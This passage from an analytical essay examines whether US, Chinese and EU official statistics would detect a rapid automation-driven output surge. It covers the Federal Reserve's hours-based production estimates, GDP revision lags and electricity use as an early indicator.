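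The error would also spread to other statistics. In its June 2026 evaluation of the index, the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that BLS uses it to estimate manufacturing productivity. If the Federal Reserve estimates an industry's output from its hours and an assumed 2% productivity gain, dividing that output by hours gives the same 2%. A government checking the productivity figures for signs of automation would therefore find only the assumed gain for these industries. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta also uses the index in its running forecast of GDP growth, so that forecast would share the error.

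### What the staff could do about it

According to the Federal Reserve, staff review the correction factors during the year, without waiting for the annual surveys, and may change them if conditions have changed significantly. They know, for instance, that output per hour tends to rise faster in expansions than in recessions. In the example above, they would have to raise the assumed growth in output per hour from 2% to 122%, which would require very strong evidence.

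Staff also use their judgement to adjust early data that look badly out of line with past experience. The Federal Reserve reports that later data usually support the direction of these changes, if not their size. That is reassuring for disruptions such as strikes and snowstorms, but during a surge the correct figures would look like errors, and careful staff might lower the first accurate reports of doubled output.

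For years, the Federal Reserve estimated battery output from a trade association's counts of lead-acid car batteries, even as carmakers moved to lithium-ion cells. Its 2024 revision added production-worker hours and estimates of lithium-ion output from Benchmark Mineral Intelligence, a private research company. Staff can therefore cover a new product once someone sells good data on it. But they made this change only after electric cars were common, and the Benchmark estimates arrive only once a year.

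The Federal Reserve has also estimated output without data on workers. After it lost its counts of communications equipment and computer servers, it estimated production of these goods from the amount of equipment in the factories and how heavily the factories used it, according to its *History of the Industrial Production Index*. The data on use came from a quarterly Census Bureau survey of plants. For an automated industry, this method would be a far better guide than hours, because the estimate would rise as factories added machines.

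But staff would need to know how much equipment each industry has. They would miss machines that companies build for themselves unless the companies reported them. According to the Federal Reserve, the Census Bureau's new annual survey no longer collects detailed information on equipment spending. The survey of plant use could at least help staff notice a problem. If existing plants reported a rise from 75% to 95% of capacity while estimated output fell, staff would see that something was wrong. They would get no such warning if new plants ran at the usual rate, even if the number of plants had doubled.

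### The electricity survey and other lost sources

For more than 30 years the Federal Reserve could also use electricity data to measure output at factories with few workers. In the 1960s its staff found that electric utilities were willing to share figures on power sales to each industry. From 1971 the index used kilowatt-hours instead of, or alongside, worker hours for many industries. The Federal Reserve says electricity use tends to follow production closely in industries that depend heavily on machinery. The electricity data were especially useful for highly automated assembly plants that made a wide range of products, because their output is hard to measure by counting goods or workers.

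The survey was voluntary, and utilities gradually stopped answering. By 2004 its coverage was nearly 40% below the 1993 peak, according to the Federal Reserve's *Electric Power Explanatory Notes*. The data had large gaps for whole regions and industries. The Federal Reserve asked the public for comments on ending the survey, received none, and published the last figures in December 2005. It switched its estimates for the 20 industries that still depended on the survey to production-worker hours, and applied the change back to 1997.

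The switch to hours worked was reasonable at the time, because the old sample was shrinking, which made it a poor indicator, and data on hours were complete and cheap to collect. But it meant that output in some of the country's most automated industries was estimated from the measure that automation distorts most. The Federal Reserve later supported the quarterly survey of plant use, partly to replace the old sample.

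Product counts have also been disappearing. In 2011, budget cuts ended the Census Bureau's Current Industrial Reports, which supplied monthly and quarterly data for about 2% of the index, and hours initially replaced them. The trade associations for bearing makers and gear makers stopped their production reports, so the Federal Reserve now relies on hours instead, from 2017 onwards for ball and roller bearings and from 2022 onwards for gears. Both industries are small, but robots need bearings and gears in their joints, so a jump in shipments of these parts would have been a useful early sign.

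### How the index handled the wartime munitions build-up

The United States used this method to measure a very fast rise in factory output during the Second World War. The Federal Reserve had added hours worked to its index only in 1940, so that it could include industries whose products nobody was counting each month. In the 1930s, economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research had found that the available product counts understated manufacturing growth because they left out new, rapidly growing industries.

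Arms production soon tested the new approach. TIME's *More Arms in the FRB Index* reported an early revision that added government arsenals, depots and shipyards, all measured by hours worked, and raised the index by an average of three points from the beginning of 1941. In October 1943, the Federal Reserve Bulletin (1943) made a much larger correction, raising the then-current level of the index by 36 points, or 18%. The corrected index showed factories and mines producing 130% more than in the summer of 1939, up from about 95% more before the correction.

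Chemicals, transport equipment and machinery accounted for about four-fifths of the correction. The *Bulletin* gives several reasons for the error. New plants were making large amounts of goods, such as magnesium, that had been too minor to have their own series. Other factories had converted to war work, so older indicators, such as rubber consumption for rubber factories, had become poor guides to their activity. Staff had also allowed much too little for rising output per hour, especially in aircraft and shipbuilding, where mass production had made workers far more efficient.

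The hours data were also flawed, because employment reports were slow to include new plants and classified others by what they had made before the war. There was no Census of Manufactures for 1941 to check the estimates against. The index was about 5% too low in late 1941. The Federal Reserve did not correct that figure for almost two years, and by then the index's error had more than tripled.

However, the index would have done much worse without the hours data. Moore (1944), in *Industrial Materials Output and Total Industrial Production in Peace and War*, compared versions of it from before the October 1943 correction. From 1939 to 1942 the full index rose by 68%, but by only 36% without the series based on hours. Most of the remaining series tracked basic materials, and a bomber takes far more work per tonne of metal than peacetime factory goods. In the 1920s and 1930s, an older index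 made up mainly of materials had never differed from the fuller one by more than about six points in a year.

Industries measured by hours made up 32% of the index before the war and 50% by June 1943, because they were growing fastest. After the correction their share was 58%. Their share could also rise in an AI-driven surge, since machinery and other complex goods would probably lead it. But American factories in the war hired more people and worked them longer. Hours rose with output, so the index rose too, even when the assumption about output per hour was poor. In an automated surge, hours would fall while output rose, and the same method could show output falling.

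During the war, the Federal Reserve also withheld several series from publication, including those for explosives and aluminium, for national security reasons. A government that saw robot production as a source of military power might do the same.

### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

Errors in the monthly estimates last until the Federal Reserve adds new annual data, usually once a year. Its revision of 24 November 2025 added data from the 2022 economic census, which were nearly three years old. These data lowered estimated growth in industrial production during 2022 by 1.7 percentage points, the largest change to any year. The revision reduced the index's estimated rise between February 2020 and August 2025 from 2.2% to roughly zero.

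The revision was larger for manufacturing. For almost three years, the official index showed American factory output growing during 2022, a fairly ordinary year, but the census showed that it had fallen. Growth in the output of business equipment, the category where robots would mostly appear, was revised down by about 3.75 percentage points for 2022.

The revision in autumn 2026 added data for 2023 and 2024 from the Annual Integrated Economic Survey. The newest survey data were nearly two years old, a shorter lag than the year before. The Federal Reserve raised its estimates of growth in 2023 and 2024 by an average of half a percentage point a year and lowered its estimate for 2025 by half a point. The revised index for October 2026 was 3.6% above its level at the end of 2022, the same rise as in the previous estimate. But the estimated rise in business equipment output over the same period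 fell to 4.5%, less than half the earlier figure.

The monthly estimates have recently been too high for equipment, whereas rapid automation would be expected to make them too low. The size of past revisions is more informative than their direction. For the years 1994 to 2022, the Federal Reserve found that annual data changed estimated growth in the total index by an average of 0.9 percentage points in either direction. The largest upward change was 1.6 points and the largest downward change was 1.9. An error of almost 11 points would be more than five times the largest of these, and staff would not have dealt with one that large since the war.

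Fresh annual data would correct such an error slowly. Suppose a surge began in January 2027 and output doubled every year. If the 2027 economic census took as long to reach the index as the 2022 one did, the first full correction would come in November 2030, when output would be about 15 times its starting level. At the faster pace of the 2026 revision, the correction would come in late 2029, when output would be seven or eight times its starting level.

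Even that correction might fall short, because the Census Bureau withholds some figures, either to protect individual companies' data or because the estimates are not good enough to publish. It withheld more manufacturing figures than usual in the 2023 survey. Federal Reserve staff then have to estimate the missing figures. If a surge were concentrated in a few giant companies, figures would be more likely to be missing for the industries where it was happening.

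The annual survey results for 2023 and 2024 also left out shipments of individual products, so the Census Bureau estimated them from each product's 2022 share of its industry's shipments. If robots made up 1% of an industry's shipments in 2022, this method would still put them at 1% in 2024, whatever their actual share. Finally, the annual figures depend on price indexes too, so the corrected output would still be too low if the producer price index missed a steep fall in robot prices.

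### Monthly figures in China and the European Union

China's monthly statistics depend less on hours worked. The National Bureau of Statistics collects reports from industrial companies whose main business brings in at least 20 million yuan a year, and publishes the growth of their value added, adjusted for price changes. It also publishes the monthly output of many products in physical units, including steel, cement, electricity and industrial robots. A robot factory with almost no workers would be included if its revenue met the threshold, and its robots could appear in a national count within weeks. If a company kept most of its robots, its revenue might stay below the threshold and the count could miss them. The bureau combines the figures for January and February because the Lunar New Year holiday moves between them, so a surge at the start of a year would take longer to show.

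Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, compiles its index from national figures about six weeks after the month ends, roughly a month later than the American index. Countries may use different methods, including product quantities, sales adjusted for price changes, and hours worked, so a surge would distort some national figures much more than others. Germany, the EU's largest industrial producer, asks factories for the value and quantity of what they make, so it doesn't have to infer output from hours worked. But its monthly production survey covers plants with at least 50 employees, so it could miss a new robot factory with a staff of 30.

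## Publication delays, revisions and slow changes of method

The monthly production index is the first of several official estimates for the same period, and the last appears years later. In the early estimates, statisticians fill many of the gaps in the data by assuming that recent trends continued, which works well unless a trend changes. Each new estimate replaces assumptions with data.

### From the event to the final figure

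BEA publishes its advance estimate of GDP about 30 days after a quarter ends, a second estimate after 60 days and a third after 90. It then doesn't revise the figures until its next annual update, usually in September. The 2026 update covered every quarter from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026, as BEA had announced in its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026). According to BEA (2026), the new data included the Census Bureau's annual business survey and statistics from tax returns.

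Comprehensive updates, which can change definitions as well as data, fall in years ending in 3 and 8, as BEA (2015) explained. They also bring in the newest detailed input-output tables. The 2017 tables that Binder used arrived with the 2023 update. If the agencies keep to their recent pace, figures on a surge that began in January 2027 would appear on these dates:

| Estimate | Published | New information | Still assumed or missing |
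|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production for January | Mid-February 2027 | Factory hours, and product counts for a third of the index | Output per hour, and the other product counts |
| Advance GDP for the first quarter | Late April 2027 | Monthly surveys, fullest for January and February | Much of March, especially inventories and services |
| Third GDP estimate | Late June 2027 | More complete monthly and quarterly data | Anything that only annual surveys and tax returns record |
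| Annual update with survey data for 2027 | Autumn 2029 | Companies' revenue and expenses for the year | The detailed mix of products and inputs |
| Comprehensive update | 2033 | The 2027 economic census and detailed input-output tables | Prices of products that BLS did not sample |

BEA reported in 2015 that more than three-fifths of the advance GDP estimate came from trend projections or indirect indicators rather than direct ones. The largest gaps were in data for the quarter's third month, and BEA listed inventories, trade and consumer services as the weakest areas. The projected share is probably lower now, because in 2015 the Census Bureau began sending BEA its data sooner (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, 2024).

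A projection can miss more growth when BEA has fewer months of data. Suppose machinery output stays at 100 a month through December and then grows by about 6% a month, fast enough to double in a year. It reaches 106, 112 and 119, so the quarter's average is 12.4% above the previous quarter's. If BEA has figures for two months and assumes no growth in the third, it estimates a rise of 10.1%. If it has no figures for the quarter and projects the old trend, it estimates no rise. Monthly surveys cover machinery shipments, so the greater danger is output that the surveys miss, such as robots that a company builds for itself.

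BEA's total of incomes, gross domestic income (GDI), should equal GDP but differs a little. A widening gap between the two could be a sign that the spending data were missing output. But the last of the regular quarterly GDI estimates comes out five months after the quarter ends, and the data that BEA adds along the way come from a census of jobs and wages, whereas in an automated surge most of the extra income would go to the owners of machines. The joint BEA and BLS account that divides growth between labour, equipment and productivity would be a natural place to look for that shift, but in April 2026 it ran only to 2024, according to BEA (2026).

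### The usual size of revisions

GDP revisions look small if one compares only the first few estimates. BEA (2026) reviewed 25 years of data and found that estimated annualized growth changed by an average of 0.52 percentage points between the advance and third estimates. These revisions have more than halved in size since 2010–2014.

The early estimates do less well when compared with the figure BEA eventually settles on. Fixler and colleagues compared them with the latest available figures for 1999 to 2022. The advance estimate of real growth was off by an average of 1.21 percentage points and the third by 1.19, so two more months of data brought almost no improvement. The errors in overall growth cancelled out over the whole period, but those in some parts of GDP did not.

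| Component of real GDP | Average size of revision, advance to latest (points) | Average revision, counting ups and downs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Consumer spending | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Business structures | 8.3 | +3.0 |
| Equipment and intellectual property | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Growth in business structures, which include factories and power plants, is the first sign of a surge that many people would look for. Early estimates of this growth have been noisy and, on average, three percentage points too low.

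Recent estimates of US GDP growth have changed considerably within weeks. BEA first put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 1.4%, then at 0.7% and finally at 0.5%, according to Reuters' *US fourth-quarter GDP growth revised lower to a 0.5% rate* (2026). BEA's estimate for the first quarter of 2026 fell from 2.0% to 1.6%, Quartz (2026) reported, then rose to 2.1% in *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026).

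Only large jumps in growth would stand out against this noise. Revisions from the third to the latest estimate have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so roughly a third of quarterly growth rates are eventually revised by more than that. In the earlier example of a machinery surge, GDP growth in the first year was 3.5 to 4.0%, against about 2% without it. One quarter's figure could not reliably distinguish the two, but a full year's average would do better because some of the errors cancel. According to an older BEA note, early estimates got the direction of GDP right 97% of the time but correctly showed whether growth was speeding up or slowing down only 72% of the time.

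A surge might well begin in one or two states, but state GDP data would be of limited help in detecting it early. BEA first publishes state GDP 90 days after the quarter ends, and from 2016 to 2024 it later revised state growth by an average of 1.9 percentage points.

### Would the agencies miss explosive growth?

Erdil and Besiroglu expect official statistics to show explosive growth if it happens. They accept that GDP figures have been slow to reflect new products such as electric vehicles, that surveys might be too infrequent to catch a short burst of growth, and that random errors make the estimates less precise. But they point to studies of revisions that found little systematic error. York and Atkinson (1997) found this for the G7 countries, and Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) and Landefeld, Seskin and Fraumeni (2008) for the United States. Fixler, Greenaway-McGrevy and Grimm (2011) looked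 at six comprehensive revisions between 1985 and 2009 and found that the size of a revision had little to do with the advance estimate, so BEA did not tend to understate growth by more when growth was fast.

They also consider free online services, which GDP mostly leaves out, and cite an estimate that counting free content would have raised US growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year from 1995 to 2014. They conclude that GDP is unlikely to miss explosive growth, because that would take large, predictable errors that competent agencies failed to correct. They take the possibility of large errors in an unknown direction more seriously. On that view, someone confident of explosive growth should be slightly less sure that the statistics will show it, and someone confident that it won't happen should think it slightly more likely that the statistics will report 30% growth anyway.

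The revision studies are good evidence that BEA's early estimates agree with its later ones, but much weaker evidence that the later ones are right. Fixler and colleagues note that nobody can observe the true value of GDP, so revisions measure reliability rather than accuracy. When the price index for processors missed most of the fall in chip prices, the early and late estimates both used that index, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

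A low average error can also hide a few very large ones. Fixler and colleagues studied 96 quarters, so a ten-point error in one of them would move the average by only about 0.1 points. The exceptions they name are the recovery after the technology bust of the early 2000s, the first quarters of the 2008–2009 recession and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The economy changed direction sharply in each of these periods, as it would at the start of a surge.

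Erdil and Besiroglu also assume away part of the problem. They define explosive growth using the figures that agencies would report under conditions at least as good as today's, with new products included and surveys frequent enough. Their claim is about whether the statistics would ever show 30% growth, so a delay of four or five years would not refute it. But such a delay would matter a great deal to a government trying to act in time.

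### How long past breaks went unnoticed

The closest tests are the two large shifts in American productivity growth since the Second World War. Output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year until 1973, by about 1.5% until the mid-1990s, and by nearly 3% again for some years afterwards. In *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004) collected forecasts published at the time to see how quickly economists noticed the shifts.

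After the slowdown, the president's Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of long-run productivity growth from 2.8% in 1970 to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. It took about five years to recognise the full extent of the change. According to Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), economists widely believe that this delay led policymakers to overestimate how fast the economy could grow and to set interest rates too low, which contributed to double-digit inflation.

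It took about four years to recognize the 1990s acceleration. The table gives estimates of long-run productivity growth, in percent a year, from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the Council and a survey of professional forecasters. The last column shows the official data for 1996 as they stood each January.

| Published in early | CBO | Council of Economic Advisers | Professional forecasters | Official growth figure for 1996 |
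|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | – |
| 1996 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | – |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Forecasters were slow to raise their productivity forecasts partly because the early data understated growth. In January 1997 the official figures showed that productivity had grown by 0.7% in 1996, below its long-run average. Two years later, the figure for 1996 had been revised to 2.5%. A comprehensive update in late 1999 also raised growth for earlier years, partly because of changes in method, and forecasts rose sharply within months.

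Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces these forecasts well:

new trend = old trend + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old trend)

An economist who follows this rule treats almost nine-tenths of any surprise as temporary. After a lasting change in growth, the estimate takes nearly six years to move halfway to the new rate. If growth jumped from 2% to 30%, the rule would put the trend at only 5.2% after one year.

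Economists would not sensibly apply the rule to a jump of that size, though, because it suits a world in which productivity growth normally varies by about 1.5 points from year to year, as much as the trend shifted in the 1970s and 1990s. A jump of 28 points would be nearly 20 times the usual variation. The history is a better guide to the less dramatic case described earlier, in which machine output doubles every year while the price halves and GDP growth settles at about 3.4%. That case closely resembles the late 1990s. After a four-year delay, machine output would be 16 times as high by the time economists agreed that something had changed.

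A model built by Kahn and Rich would have detected the 1990s acceleration in productivity within two years, using only the data available at each date. The model tracks productivity together with workers' pay and consumer spending per hour worked, on the theory that all three share one long-run trend. It estimates the probability that the economy is in a period of fast growth, about 2.9% a year, or slow growth, about 1.3%. In an earlier version of the work, Kahn and Rich (2003) concluded that productivity data alone were not enough and that the pay and spending data made detection possible.

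The success is impressive, but the model was designed after the event and would suit an automated surge badly. Pay would not keep up with output if robots did the work, and consumption would lag if the economy put most of its extra output into machines. Two of the model's three series would then count against a genuine surge. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2005, when the model indicated slower productivity growth because of weak pay figures, until BLS revised those figures upwards.

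Faster data would not have removed the whole delay either. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, found that growth figures for later years affected estimates of trend growth more than corrections to existing data did. An extreme case is the CBO's estimate of underlying growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and equipment do not explain. The estimate for 2010 began at 1.2% and rose to about 3% in 2021, because the CBO changed its view of how far the economy had been from full capacity. The official figure for actual productivity growth in 2010 had hardly changed.

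Statisticians may also deliberately remove a sudden change from the data. In January 2026 a price index for legal services showed an unprecedented rise that no other data supported, so BEA replaced it with a lower estimate. That decision was reasonable, but a surge in robot production might also first appear as one unusual reading in a single series, and statisticians would have to decide whether to believe it before electricity, steel or trade figures could confirm it.

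### The 2025 shutdown

A government shutdown can add to these delays. The federal government shut down in October and November 2025, for longer than ever before. BEA cancelled the advance GDP estimate due on 30 October and published two estimates for the third quarter instead of the usual three, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). The first came out in December, almost two months late, and put growth at 4.3%. Many of the main source data were also late, so BEA had to combine the methods it normally uses for its advance and second estimates (BEA, 2025).

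BEA's release schedule took months to recover. The agency published its third estimate of GDP for the last quarter of 2025 on 9 April, instead of the usual end of March, and the schedule was back to normal by June.

A two-month delay matters little compared with the years it takes for annual survey data to be included in GDP. Even if output were doubling every year, it would grow by only about 12% in two months. The more serious risk is that a shutdown holds up many sources at once, so nobody can check one against another. The loss of source data, such as the utilities' survey of factory electricity use and the Census Bureau's product reports, attracts less attention than a shutdown but lasts much longer.

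### Would the agencies adapt in time?

Erdil and Besiroglu think statistical agencies would change along with the economy. An explosion in output would put statisticians under pressure to track it, their budgets would probably grow roughly in line with the economy, and better technology would help them collect data. Korinek and McKelvey expect the agencies to fall behind unless governments act before the gaps in AI statistics become serious. Counting research and development as investment in the national accounts, for example, took decades from the first proposal.

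They are particularly worried about finance ministries and central banks. A ministry that bases ten-year revenue forecasts on conventional data would give too little weight to a collapse in wage tax revenue. A central bank might keep setting interest rates for a slow-growing economy until the surge appeared in the figures all at once.

There is evidence for both views, but it concerns different kinds of change. BEA can alter its timetable and source data fairly quickly. BEA says it has published monthly personal income figures at the same time as GDP since February 2026, and that it combined several quarterly releases into one in April. In October it announced that it will also speed up its statistics on multinational companies from 2027. In its 2026 annual update, it replaced a consumer price index for software with a mixture of several indexes, the kind of change that fast-improving products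 need.

New categories and definitions take far longer to introduce. For example, it took 15 years for mobile phones to be added to the consumer price index. High stakes do not necessarily speed up changes. Even during the Second World War, the Federal Reserve took almost two years to correct its production index.

The argument about budgets is also partly circular, because Congress would have to notice the surge before it gave the agencies more money to measure it, and the official figures might show only a mild boom in the early years. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they know little about how the agencies work. Their argument is stronger for a surge that builds over decades, as the growth in their wider analysis might, than for one in which output doubles every year.

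BEA can make modest changes to definitions in an annual update but saves larger ones for comprehensive updates. The next comprehensive update is due in 2028, so a new treatment of automated factories that was not ready by then would normally have to wait until 2033.

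## Electricity use as a warning signal

Measuring electricity use avoids several of the problems that slow down GDP statistics. A kilowatt-hour is the same from one decade to the next, so statisticians can add up electricity use without a price index or product codes. Suppliers meter almost all of it to bill customers. A robot also uses electricity whether its maker sells it or keeps it. But a rise in electricity use could also come from a hot summer or a new data centre.

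### Who measures electricity use, and how quickly

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, publishes the main American figures on electricity use. The fastest are in its Hourly Electric Grid Monitor, which shows demand within about an hour, according to EIA (2020). The data are reported automatically by balancing authorities, the organisations that keep supply and demand equal in each part of the grid. Figures for areas within the largest authorities follow a day or two later. The monitor does not separate demand from homes, offices and factories, and most of the variation in demand comes from temperature, the time of day and the day of the week.

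EIA publishes electricity sales by sector each month, with a delay of about two months. It published the August 2026 figures on 23 October. Figures for recent months are estimates from a sample of utilities. According to EIA's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026), the figures for all of 2025 were still preliminary in August 2026.

EIA collects detailed data on each manufacturing industry through its Manufacturing Energy Consumption Survey, which it runs every four years. The survey samples about 15,000 plants, representing 97 to 98% of manufacturing payroll, according to BIC Magazine's *U.S. manufacturing energy consumption has continued to increase since 2010 low*. A highly automated plant pays little in wages, so it could easily fall within the 2 or 3% of payroll that the survey doesn't cover.

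Results from EIA's *Manufacturing Energy Consumption Survey* arrive late. The survey's schedule shows that the 2022 results came out in stages between August 2025 and March 2026. If a surge began in January 2027, the first survey after that would be for 2030, and at the same pace its results would start to come out in August 2033. The estimates are also imprecise. In EIA's *Preliminary estimates show increased total U.S. manufacturing energy consumption in 2022*, factories' electricity purchases rose by 7.4% between 2018 and 2022, with a standard error of 4.4%, so the true change could have been close to zero. The Federal Reserve's monthly survey of power sales to each industry would have been much faster, but it ended in 2005.

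### Power generated on site

The hourly demand figures leave out power that a site generates for itself, whether from rooftop solar panels or a large factory's own power plant. Grid operators often do not meter smaller generators on local networks either. In New York, for example, the grid operator does not meter most of the state's solar plants (EIA, 2025). EIA's monthly generation figures do include those plants, because they cover every grid-connected power plant of at least one megawatt. A factory with its own generators and no grid connection could be missing from both the hourly and monthly figures.

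Sales figures also omit the power that a site generates for itself, since it is never sold. The energy researcher Koomey, in *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP*, adds on-site solar power back into the national totals and notes that this correction used to be unimportant but is now large and growing fast.

On-site generation is still unusual in manufacturing. EIA found in its 2022 survey that fewer than 1% of plants had cogeneration equipment, which produces electricity and useful heat together. Data centres may make on-site generation much more common. Because grid connections are slow, American developers are building gas-fired generators beside their data centres. The International Energy Agency's 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of such generators may power data centres by 2030, mostly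 in the United States. If they ran continuously, they would produce about 130 to 240 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) a year, equal to 13 to 23% of all US industrial electricity sales in 2025. Actual output would be lower, because a reliable on-site supply needs 30 to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses.

Robot factories could also generate their own power. Gas deliveries would give some indication of how much they used, but a factory that built its own solar panels and batteries would buy no fuel, so its power supply would be as hard to detect as the robots it kept for its own use.

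### How much output a kilowatt-hour represents

Economists describe the link between output and electricity with an elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in output ÷ percentage change in electricity use

With an elasticity of 2, a 10% rise in electricity use goes with a 20% rise in output. Some studies instead divide electricity growth by output growth, so figures from different studies may not be directly comparable.

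The elasticity depends heavily on which part of the economy is growing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that industry produces 20% of a country's output and uses 80% of its electricity, and services account for the rest of both.

| What grows by 10% | Change in output | Change in electricity use | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry only | +2% | +8% | 0.25 |
| Services only | +8% | +2% | 4 |
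| Both | +10% | +10% | 1 |

A surge in factory output would raise electricity use much faster than GDP, at least until industry became a large part of the economy. An AI boom in office work could instead raise GDP faster than electricity use. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1 to 4% by 2035, because it expects most of that growth to be in services and in rich countries.

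The American elasticity has changed several times. Before 1973, electricity use grew faster than GDP as homes and factories installed more electrical equipment. From then until the mid-1990s, the two grew at almost the same rate, so the elasticity was about 1. After that, GDP grew faster. Koomey found no growth in electricity use between 2018 and 2023, so the elasticity for that period is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Electricity use grew by 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025.

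The American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE 2016), a non-profit group, attributed the earlier slowdown partly to building codes, appliance efficiency standards and utilities' efficiency programmes. It said the weather and a shift from heavy manufacturing to services probably played a role too. Prices also matter. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, total energy use stayed roughly flat while GDP kept growing.

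Electricity use and output are more closely linked over short periods. *Electricity Use as an Indicator of U.S. Economic Activity* (Arora and Lieskovsky, 2016) found a correlation as high as 89% between growth in electricity use and growth in real GDP over 40 years. The correlation shows that the two growth rates rise and fall together, but not how much output rises for a given rise in electricity use. EIA's *U.S. economy and electricity demand growth are linked, but relationship is changing* similarly distinguishes short-term changes, which usually go together, from long-term trends, which have diverged in rich countries. This suggests that electricity use is a better guide to sudden changes in output than to gradual ones.

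Efficiency gains could hide part of a surge in output. If engineers halved the electricity needed to make each product while output doubled, electricity use would not change. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save about 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035, far too little to offset a doubling of output, but that estimate does not account for factories that AI has redesigned from scratch. Electricity use is an especially poor measure of how much work AI itself does, because the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year.

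### Following the 2020 recession

The COVID-19 recession gave economists a chance to test electricity use as a fast indicator. In the Federal Reserve note *Electricity Demand as a High-Frequency Economic Indicator*, Blonz and Williams (2020) used hourly data from the grid that meets about 90% of Texas's electricity demand. They estimated how much electricity Texans would normally use given the temperature, hour, day of the week and time of year, then measured how far actual use differed from that.

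Total electricity use was 4 to 8% below normal in the first months of the pandemic and had almost recovered by August, but use varied widely between types of customer. Small businesses cut their use by up to 17% during the lockdown and then mostly recovered. Large commercial and industrial users were still using about 10% less than normal in August, while homes used about 8% more because people were staying in them.

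Cicala's *Powering Work from Home* (2020) found the same pattern nationally in EIA's monthly reports from individual utilities. In the second quarter of 2020, industrial use fell by 14% and commercial use by 12%, but residential use rose by 10%, so total use fell by only 3.5%. By July the total was back to normal, although businesses were still using 5% less than usual. After the 2008 financial crisis, industrial use fell by 10 to 15% within a couple of months, commercial use took over a year to fall by 10%, and residential use hardly changed. Total use therefore responded differently in the two recessions, although industrial use fell by similar amounts.

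Cicala concluded that nobody had yet worked out how to convert changes in electricity use into changes in output. Blonz and Williams reached a similar view and recommended using electricity use mainly to date the start of a downturn and the recovery. In a surge, electricity use could likewise show a change before economists could estimate its size.

Blonz and Williams also found a case in which electricity data showed a disruption that hours data missed. Hurricane Harvey reached Texas on 25 August 2017, after the week that the BLS survey of factory hours covers, so the August hours showed no effect. Federal Reserve staff had to use county employment and the severity of the storm to estimate the damage to industrial production. Electricity use in Texas fell by about 15%, and large businesses did not return to normal until mid-September. Electricity data would also help if robots replaced workers,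 since electricity use would rise as hours fell.

Simple comparisons with earlier years are less reliable than these studies because weather can change electricity demand by several percent from one spring to the next. The Congressional Research Service (2020) reported that demand in many states was 9 to 13% below previous years in March and April 2020, while states such as Florida saw little change. Such figures need a temperature adjustment before they are of much use as evidence about the economy.

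### Checking China's growth figures

Economists have used electricity use for years to check China's official growth figures. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then a provincial leader and later China's premier, reportedly told an American diplomat that GDP figures were "for reference only". He preferred to follow electricity use, rail freight and bank lending. Railways charge by weight, so they had a reason to record freight accurately.

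Testing such indicators requires a measure of activity that Chinese officials do not control. Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel (2015), in *Is China Fudging its Figures?*, used exports to China and Hong Kong as recorded by the United States, Japan and the euro area. They tried all 1,023 possible combinations of ten Chinese indicators, including electricity and rail freight. For each, they calculated the first principal component, the weighted average that captures as much of the indicators' shared movement as possible, and tested how well it matched growth in these exports.

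For 2008 to 2014, rail freight was the best single indicator and accounted for 75% of the variation in export growth. Official GDP came next, very slightly ahead of electricity. Electricity, rail freight, raw materials and retail sales together accounted for 88%, and adding GDP did not improve the match.

But before 2008, the four-indicator combination had ranked only 612th of the 1,023 and accounted for just 13% of the variation. Fernald and colleagues therefore warned against relying on a small, fixed set of indicators. A surge would change an economy's structure much faster than China's changed in those years, so weights that suited the past might quickly become useless.

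Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, used a different check, satellite records of how bright Chinese provinces were at night from 2004 to 2013. Errors in satellite readings come from clouds and ageing sensors, so they should be unrelated to errors in Chinese statistics. Under that assumption, comparing the provinces shows how much weight to give each indicator. The national light figures were too erratic to use directly, partly because a more sensitive satellite began recording in 2010.

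Li's index weighted bank loans, electricity and rail freight equally. Clark and colleagues found that the best weights were 59% for loans, 33% for electricity and only 8% for freight. With these weights, they estimated growth in late 2015 at 8.2%, with a 95% interval from 7.1 to 9.2%, against an official rate of 6.6% on the same scale. Freight and electricity growth fell sharply that year while lending kept growing, so the large weight on loans explains most of the result.

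The weight on electricity is also uncertain, because street lamps and shop signs run on electricity and could link electricity use to night-time light for reasons unrelated to output. When Clark and colleagues made the most cautious correction for this, the weight on electricity became negative. The correct weight is probably somewhere between that estimate and their main one.

The two studies disagree most about rail freight. This may be partly because other countries' exports to China consist mainly of goods, so they favour indicators of goods production, while city lights also reflect shops and offices. The trade comparison is the more relevant test for detecting a surge in physical output. Bank loans would be a poor guide, because a company that financed its own factories would not need them.

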